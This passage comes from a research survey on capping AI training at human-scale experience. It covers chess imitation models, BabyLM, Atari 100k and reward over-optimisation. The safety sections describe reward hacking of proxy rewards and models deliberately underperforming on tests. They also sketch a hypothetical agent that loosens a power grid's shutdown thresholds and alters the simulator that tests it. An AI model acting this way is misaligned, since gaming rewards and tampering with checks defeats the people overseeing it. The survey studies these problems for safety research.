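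Cotterell's argument is conceptual and he reports no experiments, so "dominated" is not a measurement. In the example of the two learners, the prior determines the outcome when informative sentences are scarce and matters less when they are common. A hundred million words contain plenty of evidence about ordinary words and constructions, so his objection is strongest for rare constructions, which are the ones linguists tend to argue about. He allows that we might learn something from the bias. If a built-in preference for simplicity made some models better at predicting reading times, that would be evidence that people share the preference, although he would still want an independent theoretical reason to believe it.

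### Giving the machine a chosen prior

If the prior matters so much when data is limited, researchers can try to choose it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) set out to give a network a preference for languages with simple descriptions before it saw any English. They began with a Bayesian model that defines artificial languages by combining a few basic operations. In one such language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B, so ACF and ACCB both belong. The model assigns higher probability to languages whose definitions need fewer operations.

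They passed this preference on through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many tasks so that it will learn the next one more easily:

1. Draw a language from the Bayesian model and generate some training strings and some test strings.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings and adjust the original network so that a fresh copy would learn this language better.
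4. Repeat with another language, 25,000 times in all.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the specially prepared network on 56 artificial languages. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to do equally well, while the prepared network came close to the Bayesian learner. To check whether the network had acquired the intended preference, they prepared another one without the operation for repetition. It did worse on languages that depend on repetition, as expected if the preparation passed on the operations they chose.

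For English, McCoy and Griffiths used 8.6 million words that parents had said to their children. They scored the networks by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The prepared network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of less than half a percent. The preparation had more effect when the networks were trained on less text. In a preprint of the same work, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that small networks trained on a thirty-second of the corpus, about 270,000 words, scored 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it.

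This fits the worked example, but large networks trained on very little English gained almost nothing from the preparation. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs enough English to adapt a bias it acquired on languages with at most ten symbols, and that a larger network has more to adjust. The preparation did help with nested phrases, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It also made networks assign a higher probability to a sentence they had just seen, but this effect survived when the researchers removed the operation they had thought responsible. They conclude that the method passes on the intended bias reliably for languages like those in the preparation, and less predictably for English.

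In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) doubt that the network acquired a prior at all. They accept that the method may produce a good starting point, but point out that nothing in the later training keeps the network close to it. In the original experiments, McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each test language for only 6 to 15 epochs, or full passes over the data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the network's errors on its training strings kept falling while its errors on new strings tended to rise, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner normally resists this kind of overfitting because its prior continues to influence it throughout learning.

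They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one of the languages, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples the network had a perfect score on this language. It had seen at most 16 As in a training string and could predict where a string should end for up to 38, so it did generalise, but the Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any number.

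In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) find that the preparation gives such networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. A single well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000 different ones. Another comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes the English results, arguing that the simulations do not show a model learning English rapidly.

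McCoy and Griffiths don't claim to have found children's biases, and they note that linguists disagree about what those are. They suggest building different candidate biases into different networks, training each on the data that people receive, and seeing which learns most like a person. Limiting the data to a human scale would help with this comparison even if the limit alone makes no network more human. After a trillion words, the networks might well behave alike, just as the child and the machine in the example are almost impossible to tell apart after three informative sentences.

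## The case that likeness comes from more human data

A machine that starts without a person's assumptions might pick some of them up by studying what people do. Some researchers train systems on large records of human behaviour, such as the moves people chose in millions of chess games, and test whether the systems make the same choices, including the mistakes. If human-likeness comes from such records, a tight cap on data is counterproductive because it removes the material a system would learn from.

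The most direct evidence comes from chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) wanted programs that play like people of a given strength. An obvious method is to weaken a superhuman program, for instance by training it less or giving it less time to compute. They note that people sometimes imagine this would make a program more human-like, though "there is no particular reason why this needs to be the case", and they tested whether it does.

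### Predicting a person's next move

The games came from Lichess, a free website where players of all skill levels play each other. Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating is about 1525, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points in games between them.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games into nine groups by rating, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, using only games between two players in the same group. They drew 10,000 games from each group for testing. They left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions per group remained.

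The program predicts one move for each position. Its move-matching accuracy is the percentage of positions in which the person played that move. Guessing at random among about 20 legal moves would score around 5%. No program can score 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Besides a high score, they wanted a program that plays like someone rated 1300 to predict 1300-rated players better than it predicts 1900-rated ones.

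### What happens when a program searches or practises less

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses moves by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Websites usually weaken such programs by limiting how far ahead they look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different limits, and these matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players.

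Leela Chess Zero is closer to the agents that an experience budget would limit. This open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero starts from random moves and learns by playing itself. A copy of the network from early in training has trained on fewer games. The table shows five such copies, each named for its rating on Leela's internal scale, which is not comparable with Lichess ratings. The last column shows how often each copy chose the same move as a model trained to imitate 1100-rated players.

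| Leela network, least trained first | Best accuracy on any group | Group it matched best | Agreement with the model of 1100-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 | 32% |
| 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 | 39% |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 | 48% |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 | 54% |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 | 57% |

If an under-practised program played like a weaker human, the early networks should have predicted weak players well. The three least trained networks did predict the lowest-rated group slightly better than the others, but each network's accuracy barely changed from group to group, and the early networks predicted everyone badly. The most trained network agreed with the model imitating a weak player far more often than the least trained one did. Weak players and early networks seem to be weak for different reasons, since someone rated 1100 already knows to recapture a piece, while an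 early network moves almost at random.

A human-scale cap would probably produce one of the early networks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mention that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, or 1.5% of that.

A later result suggests that less practice reduces a network's accuracy at matching human moves by less than the earlier study found. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested Leela networks labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 on a different set of games and got average accuracies of 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0%. The labels may not refer to the same networks in both studies. Even so, the 1500 network did not resemble a weak human player, since it matched 48.7% of moves by the strongest of three groups of players and only 40.5% by the weakest.

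In both comparisons, the learner starts from scratch and never sees a human game. If Zador's argument about inherited wiring is right, we would expect much the same result, and a capped learner with more human-like biases might do better. The evidence counts against the simpler idea that an ordinary agent given less practice will play like a weaker human player.

### Training on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns to predict the move a person of a certain rating will play, rather than the move most likely to win. They trained nine versions, one for each rating group, on 12 million human games each. Maia doesn't look ahead. When they let it explore a few continuations before choosing, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

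The five versions reported in detail reached between 50.8% and 52.9%, and each did best on players close to the rating it had trained on. The worst result for any version was 46%, when the one trained on 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated ones, which equals Leela's best result on any group.

Maia also predicted human mistakes better than Leela did. The researchers measured how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning, and Maia was more accurate across almost the whole range, including on serious errors. This matters because a program could match many human moves just by finding the obvious good ones. A separate network, trained to predict whether a person was about to blunder, was right 71.7% of the time on a test where half the moves were blunders.

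No human has had as much chess experience as Maia. However, 12 million games would also have been plenty for Leela, so the contrast between the two is mainly evidence about the kind of data. Learning how much the amount of data matters would also require versions of Maia trained on far fewer human games, which the comparison doesn't include.

Attempts to imitate individual players give a better idea of how much human data is needed. According to *Matilda* (2026), which describes a program that models strong players and individuals, earlier researchers improved Maia's accuracy on a particular person by 4 to 5 percentage points through extra training on that person's games. This took at least 5,000 games, and about 1,000 weren't enough. A newer method, Maia4All, from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs only about 20 games by the new player. So few are enough only because it first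 learns from a pool of other players, with around 2,500 games from each, and then finds which of them the newcomer resembles.

### Better imitation since 2020

The nine original versions of Maia learned separately, so together they gave an odd picture of how people improve. They might predict that players at one level find the right move, players at the next level make a terrible mistake, and players above that find the right move again. Tang and colleagues replaced them with Maia-2, a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original versions. This is a step towards matching the order in which people learn, though in most positions the probability still doesn't rise steadily.

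*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with its own model, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The table includes Allie, a model that learns from whole game records.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
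| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages Maia-2, which trained on slower games. Still, the smallest Maia-3 outperforms it with less than a quarter of the parameters. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to a design that treats each square as a separate input and adapts to the way pieces move. Showing the model the previous seven positions also helped. When they put the same design into Leela, it became more than 100 rating points stronger. So the gains since 2020 come partly from building in a suitable bias, as people who stress the starting point would recommend, and not only from more human data.

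Move-matching is also a flawed measure of likeness, because it rewards predictability. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that it misses the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose that 60% of players in a position castle and 40% push a pawn. A model that always castles matches 60% of their moves. A model that plays each move as often as the players do matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. The second model scores lower even though it behaves more like the group.

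### Larger training sets and human errors in vision

Outside games, the best-known evidence that more data makes models more humanlike comes from image recognition. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) asked 90 people to sort distorted pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, into 16 categories, such as chair or dog. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second. The researchers gave the same pictures to 52 models whose training sets ranged from about one million images to nearly a billion.

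They wanted to know whether models fail on the same pictures as people. Two observers who are usually right will agree often by chance, so the researchers corrected for this:

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A person and a model count as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each gets 80% of pictures right and their errors are independent, they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them. If they instead agree on 84%, their error consistency is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$.

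On 5 of the 17 sets of pictures, including the sketches and silhouettes, models with larger training sets made more human-like errors. On the other 12, a large gap between models and people remained, and models that were more accurate on the distorted pictures did not make more human-like errors. One model, Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images and was more accurate than people overall, but it made different errors from them. CLIP, which trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, came closest to people. Geirhos and colleagues could not trace this to a single cause, but they concluded that the amount of data was probably not the explanation, given Noisy Student's results.

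They also found that the errors a model makes can depend more on what it trains on than on its design. When tested on sketches, two models with different designs that had trained on the same photographs had an error consistency of 0.74. When one of those designs was trained instead on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks, its error consistency with the version trained on the original photographs was only 0.44.

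These results describe models from 2021, and they are weaker evidence against a cap than they first appear. A person who took in one picture a second for 16 waking hours a day would see a million pictures in about 17 days, and 940 million, the largest training set, in about 45 years. The count is crude, since one second's view is usually much like the last. But by this count the models became more human-like as their training sets grew towards a human amount, so a human-scale cap might not have prevented the change. The training images were also mostly not records of human behaviour, apart from the labels and text people had attached to them.

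### Centaur and its critics

Centaur extends imitation to the choices people make in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition, and an article in *Nature* followed in 2025. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a large collection of recorded human decisions. Their method left the original model fixed and trained a small number of added weights, so Centaur still has what Llama learned from up to about 100,000 times as many words as a person hears by age 13.

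*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, grants that the model does remarkably well on the "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests that Binz and colleagues devised, and that its internal representations seem to move closer to human behaviour during training. It disputes whether this makes Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the mind works in every kind of task. Centaur may predict human behaviour successfully without working in a similar way to the human mind.

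*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good fit can mislead. Psychologists design experiments so that a few conditions separate rival theories. If 10 trials in 100 do so, a model could fail on those 10, predict the other 90 perfectly, and be 90% accurate while supporting the wrong theory. The reading-time results also suggest that a larger model is not always a better match.

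The main reply is that Centaur's breadth makes it harder to attribute its fit to chance or convenient choices in the analysis. Shah and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that covers many related findings. This breadth doesn't address the worry about mechanism. For that, they want researchers to compare models that differ in controlled ways, including in how they were trained, and they mention BabyLM as an opportunity to do this.

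Centaur can be human-like without being a good theory of the mind, because human-likeness is about behaviour. But Centaur does not show whether the likeness depends on the large amount of text it was trained on. Researchers could train a model on 100 million words, tune it on the same human decisions and see how well it predicts people. If it did as well as Centaur, the likeness would come mainly from the human decisions, and capping the other training data would barely reduce it.

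### What imitation leaves out and what it leaves in

A system can only imitate what its records contain. Maia learned from moves alone, and its training set left out moves that players made with less than 30 seconds left on their clocks. It therefore had no examples from which to learn to panic when short of time or to resign a lost game. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced Allie, added thinking times and resignations to what the model had to predict, and Allie learned to "ponder" at critical positions. Each further human trait may need its own records. A person's limits, in contrast, apply to every task, including tasks that nobody has recorded.

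Imitators also keep knowledge that a cap would have removed. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines Maia-2's internal activity when it imitates a weak player. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect from this activity which of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, applied to a position. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and this hardly changed with the rating setting. Even when it played badly, the network still represented the threats it failed to deal with.

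Jiao and colleagues next used positions that involved one concept at a time to retrain only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a move. On new positions of the same type, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only the network's activity at its highest setting.

The starting figure is low partly because the researchers selected positions where weak play goes wrong. Each retrained layer also did poorly on concepts other than the one it was retrained for, and the 172 concepts don't include plans several moves deep. Maia-2 is a special case because a single network is trained to imitate players of every strength. The original Maia for 1100-rated players was trained only on their games and may have learned less. Human beginners also overlook threats they understand.

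Even so, the experiment distinguishes playing like a beginner from being unable to play better. Someone who wants a practice partner that plays like a beginner can use Maia-2 regardless of what else it has learned, but it shouldn't be relied on as a system that cannot play better than a beginner, because a small amount of retraining restores much of the stronger play.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the moves in records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in them. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often, can make this possible. Suppose that in some type of position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitation would also go wrong 60% of the time. But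 the best move is still the most common one, because the mistakes are split among six moves. A model that always plays the most probable move will therefore never go wrong there. The same trained network can be as fallible as the players it learned from or better than all of them, depending on the sampling temperature, which users can change without retraining it.

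## The case for a cap as a limit on ability

A trained system with less practice knows less and has had less chance to find harmful ways of earning its reward. For someone worried about what the system might do, either effect could justify a cap on experience, even if the cap doesn't make the system any more like a person.

### The few explicit proposals

Researchers have seldom proposed limiting experience for safety, and the closest proposals don't use a human lifetime as the measure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recommend constraining what AI systems can do. One of their two methods is early stopping, in which an agent learns from its environment "only for a limited period of time". The other keeps the system close to its initial behaviour. They say both can be seen as limiting how much an agent finds out about its environment,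 which is nearly an experience budget. They don't say how long the learning period should be, and they point out that such limits also reduce the good a system can do.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) fear that people will lose control of general-purpose AI, so in *Take Goodhart Seriously* they call for a "principled limit" on how hard developers optimise it. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use models too small to improve beyond a certain point. Maier and colleagues don't propose a figure either.

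Other safety proposals restrict the kind of experience an agent gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses filtering training data, such as removing virology papers that might help someone do dangerous biology. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving systems read-only web access, or none, during training. *Position* (2025) concerns how long a system runs rather than how long it trains, and would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own.

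The forum essay *Bounded AI might be viable* gives one reason there are so few proposals. It argues that the biggest AI companies expect more benefit from unlimited systems, so they aren't interested in ones that are safe because they are limited.

### How further training can do harm

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, a measurable reward that approximates it. Training usually improves the real outcome at first, but with more training the system may exploit the places where the proxy is wrong, so its reward rises while the real outcome gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

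In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. They used a large "gold" model in place of a human judge because human judgements are expensive. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher, then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

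One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of a hundred was a description of a tornado. The proxy liked it much better than the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

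$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the gain in gold score, and the distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the system's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

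For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which are invented values. With 1,000 answers the divergence is 5.91, so $d = 2.43$ and the gain is $2.43 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 2.43) = 0.95$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
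| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ and would fall to zero at about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted results with up to 60,000.

In their reinforcement learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Limiting training steps therefore also limits $d$, and prevents over-optimisation if training stops before the peak. But where the peak falls depends on how good the proxy is, which is unrelated to how much experience a person gets. The language models had also already trained on a great deal of text before these runs. The curves are evidence for limiting practice on a flawed reward, but they provide little evidence about limiting everything a system learns from.

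They are also evidence against limiting human feedback. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that exploitation of the proxy is more apparent when the proxy is trained on less data. A safety cap that counted human feedback towards the budget could make a system more dangerous, because the system would be trained on less information about what people want.

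### A rule for when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop training if nobody can see the true reward. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and a reward function gives the direction in which total reward rises fastest. Training on a proxy reward moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible, and then along the edge. Moving along the edge can lower the true reward if its direction is somewhat different from the proxy's.

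Suppose that the angle between the two directions is at most $\theta$. Let $g_i$ be the proxy reward gained per unit of movement at step $i$, and $g_{\max}$ the most that movement in any direction could gain. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$g_i < g_{\max} \sin\theta$$

If $\theta$ is 30°, training should stop when the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate. The path is then more than 60° from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be 30° from the proxy's on the side away from the path. That would put it more than 90° from the path, so further training might lower the true reward.

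Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but it never fell with the rule in place. Because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

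The guarantee assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a correct upper bound on $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the rule may give no protection. The proxy's gain per unit of movement should also shrink steadily as training goes on. If it doesn't, the agent is still safe but may stop at a worse point than necessary. Applying the rule to a large system would mean estimating how often the system takes each action in each situation, and these estimates can be inaccurate and take a lot of computation.

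### Later evidence on when to stop

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from 2022 also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a system should move from its starting point given the amount of feedback. They proved, for a simplified model, that the true gain cannot exceed

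$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Taking $p$ as 1, 300,000 comparisons make the logarithm 13.3, and allowing a divergence above that doesn't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons make it 15.6, which raises the ceiling by only 8%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, gains followed a curve of this form closely. So the right limit on optimisation depends on how much people have told the system about their preferences, and it rises very slowly as they tell it more.

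Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can start exploiting a proxy reward early, within about 50 training steps in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). A developer who watches for this exploitation may do better than one who fixes the amount of training in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for it. Stopping training when the detector raised an alarm produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4, than a standard penalty on KL divergence did.

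*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a remedy other than stopping, which is to train an agent against a set of plausible proxies so that it gains less from exploiting the flaws of any one.

Marklund and colleagues give the most general argument for a limit. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about what people want. If the agent is suitably constrained and has a suitable proxy, it needs only a little information to do better than an agent with none. They call this Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't show how to find a useful level of constraint. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, although they extend it to groups of similar outcomes.

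### Experience and computation

A limit on experience is easy to confuse with a limit on computation, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI might transform the economy, using six estimates of the computation that training such an AI might take. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists these "biological anchors". One of them, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a human brain performs while it matures. Cotra used this anchor for forecasting and did not propose it as a limit.

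The amount of computation depends on how one counts operations in a brain, which is very uncertain. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, 18 years come to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The table applies that rate to three imaginary learners, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token or game decision.

| Learner | Experience | Operations | Equivalent brain time |
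|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 100 million parameters, one pass | 150 million tokens | $9 \times 10^{16}$ | 90 seconds |
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters, 1,000 passes | the same 150 million tokens | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | 29 years |
| Game agent, 1 million parameters, 7.5 decisions a second | 45,000 years of play | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 18 hours |

The two language models are trained on the same text, about as much as BabyLM's larger limit allows, but one uses ten million times as much computation as the other. The game agent has as much practice as OpenAI Five had, but uses less computation than a human brain does in a day. A cap on computation at the lifetime anchor would therefore allow the game agent, even though it exceeds a human-scale cap on experience.

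Current law sets thresholds for computation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is over 300 years of brain time at the same rate. All three learners are far below that threshold. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains, such thresholds identify the models that have to meet legal requirements such as reporting and evaluation. They are not caps, because a developer who meets those requirements may use more computation.

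### Objections

An experience budget measures what goes into a system, but the danger depends on what the system can do, and two learners with the same budget can differ enormously in ability. The best argument for a budget is that developers can count hours or words before and during training, whereas they can test abilities only once a system has them. Tests can also mislead, and Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed. They add that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful, so a margin is prudent. Although a budget still doesn't measure ability, these are good reasons to use one alongside tests, perhaps to decide when testing must begin.

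A more serious problem is that a cap rewards developers for building more efficient learners. If the experience needed to learn a given skill halved every year, then after ten years an agent under a fixed cap could learn what had once taken 1,024 times as much experience. Defenders can answer that developers want efficiency anyway, because experience costs money, and that regulators could lower the cap as learners improve. But a lowered cap would no longer be human-scale. In Atari games it would already have to be below the human tester's two hours, since some agents now beat the tester's scores within that limit. This objection seems decisive against treating a human-scale cap as a permanent safeguard.

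Half-trained systems can also fail in ways that no person would. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail to recognise one on another background. In the 2024 work on direct alignment, smaller models and those with less room to move from their starting point relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. The best reply, from Marklund and colleagues, is that causing a catastrophe requires competence. An untrained robot falls over. A coding agent that acts at random on a power grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a very capable agent, rewarded for fewer outages, might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code.

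That reply works for systems that are incompetent at everything, though it doesn't rule out ordinary accidents. It is much weaker for a language model trained on trillions of words and then only briefly on a new reward. Such a model is competent from the start but may have learned its goal badly, and capping only the reward training would leave most of its abilities in place.

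## What the budget has to count

A limit on reward training leaves out everything a language model was trained on beforehand. A simple count can also miss the experience a learner gains by going over the same material many times, practising in a simulation, or learning from a teacher with far more experience. If a lot of experience goes uncounted, a cap won't make a contest fair or help us learn much about human learning.

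The main tests differ in what they count toward the budget. They include BabyLM, Atari 100k and two newer tests that compare machines with people on unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives models ten tries at a little-known board game.

| Does the limit or score cover it? | BabyLM, 2026 | Atari 100k | ARC-AGI-3 | Earthborne Rangers |
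|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text or play | Yes, in words | Yes, in steps | Yes, in actions | Yes, in playthroughs |
| Studying the same material again | Yes | No | No | No |
| Material the learner generates itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| The learner's earlier training | Yes | Agents usually start untrained | No | No |
| Tuning the learner's design | No | No | No | No |

### Reading the same text again

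The BabyLM organisers at first let entrants train on their text as many times as they liked. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in their call for papers for *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, gave three reasons: small models usually need several passes to reach their best performance, people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from the memory, and the organisers wanted entrants to be free to innovate. They didn't expect repetition to matter much, because in their own trials more than a couple of passes brought minor gains at most. But in that year's competition, entries that made more passes did better.

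In 2025 the organisers of the BabyLM competition capped total exposure, counting every repeat. The limit is 100 million words for the track that allows 10 million words of text and a billion for the others, or about ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons for the cap in *BabyLM Turns 3*. Children don't hear everything tens or hundreds of times, so heavy repetition is developmentally implausible, even if remembering counts as some repetition. Many passes also take a lot of computing power, which favours rich research groups in a competition meant to open the field to small ones.

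The organisers considered capping computation but decided against it, because they thought that entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does and that entrants would find operations harder to count than words. The exposure cap seems to have helped with the second aim, since Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and scores in the 2025 text-only tracks.

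In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that ten passes through the data still give a model an advantage, because an infant is exposed to the data only once. They add that the organisers never justified their appeal to memory, even though that appeal assumes a lot about how children learn syntax.

The 21,000 words a day that a child might hear already include repeats, such as favourite books and everyday phrases, so a fair comparison counts the model's repeats too. At that rate, a child would take 130 years to hear a billion words and 13 years to hear 100 million. By this count, the smaller track, in which a model reads 10 million words ten times, is the closest to a childhood. The match is still loose, since a child's 100 million words are much more varied than ten copies of the same 10 million.

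### How often an Atari agent studies its two hours

Atari 100k doesn't limit how many times an agent can train on the same step of play. A typical agent saves the screen, action and reward from each step and trains on batches drawn from this store. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per new step of play. With a replay ratio of $R$ and $B$ steps in a batch, the agent uses each stored step $R \times B$ times on average.

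Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, built an agent called BBF with a replay ratio of 8. If its batches hold 32 steps, the usual size for agents descended from DQN, then

$$8 \times 32 = 256 \text{ uses per step} \qquad\qquad 256 \times 111 \text{ minutes} \approx 474 \text{ hours}$$

Watching that much recorded play would take someone 59 days at eight hours a day. The same calculation for DQN, which made one update every four steps, gives $0.25 \times 32 = 8$ uses, in line with the figure from Lake and colleagues. On Frostbite, DQN therefore trained on about 7,400 hours of play, counting repeats. That is only about 16 times as much as BBF, although DQN had 500 times as much new play.

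The replay ratio alone can be misleading. EfficientZero, another agent built for this limit, makes only 1.2 updates per step, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so it reuses its experience slightly more often. Individual steps also vary around the average of 256 uses, because early steps have more chances to be sampled than late ones. Each use of a step also includes the rewards of the next three to ten steps.

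BBF can benefit from so much repetition only because its network is periodically reset, which people cannot do with their brains. Networks that train repeatedly on their early experience tend to fit it too closely, so Schwarzer and colleagues reset BBF every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play at this replay ratio. Each reset returns the network's last layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway toward random values. The network then relearns from the stored steps, an exact record of experience that people don't have.

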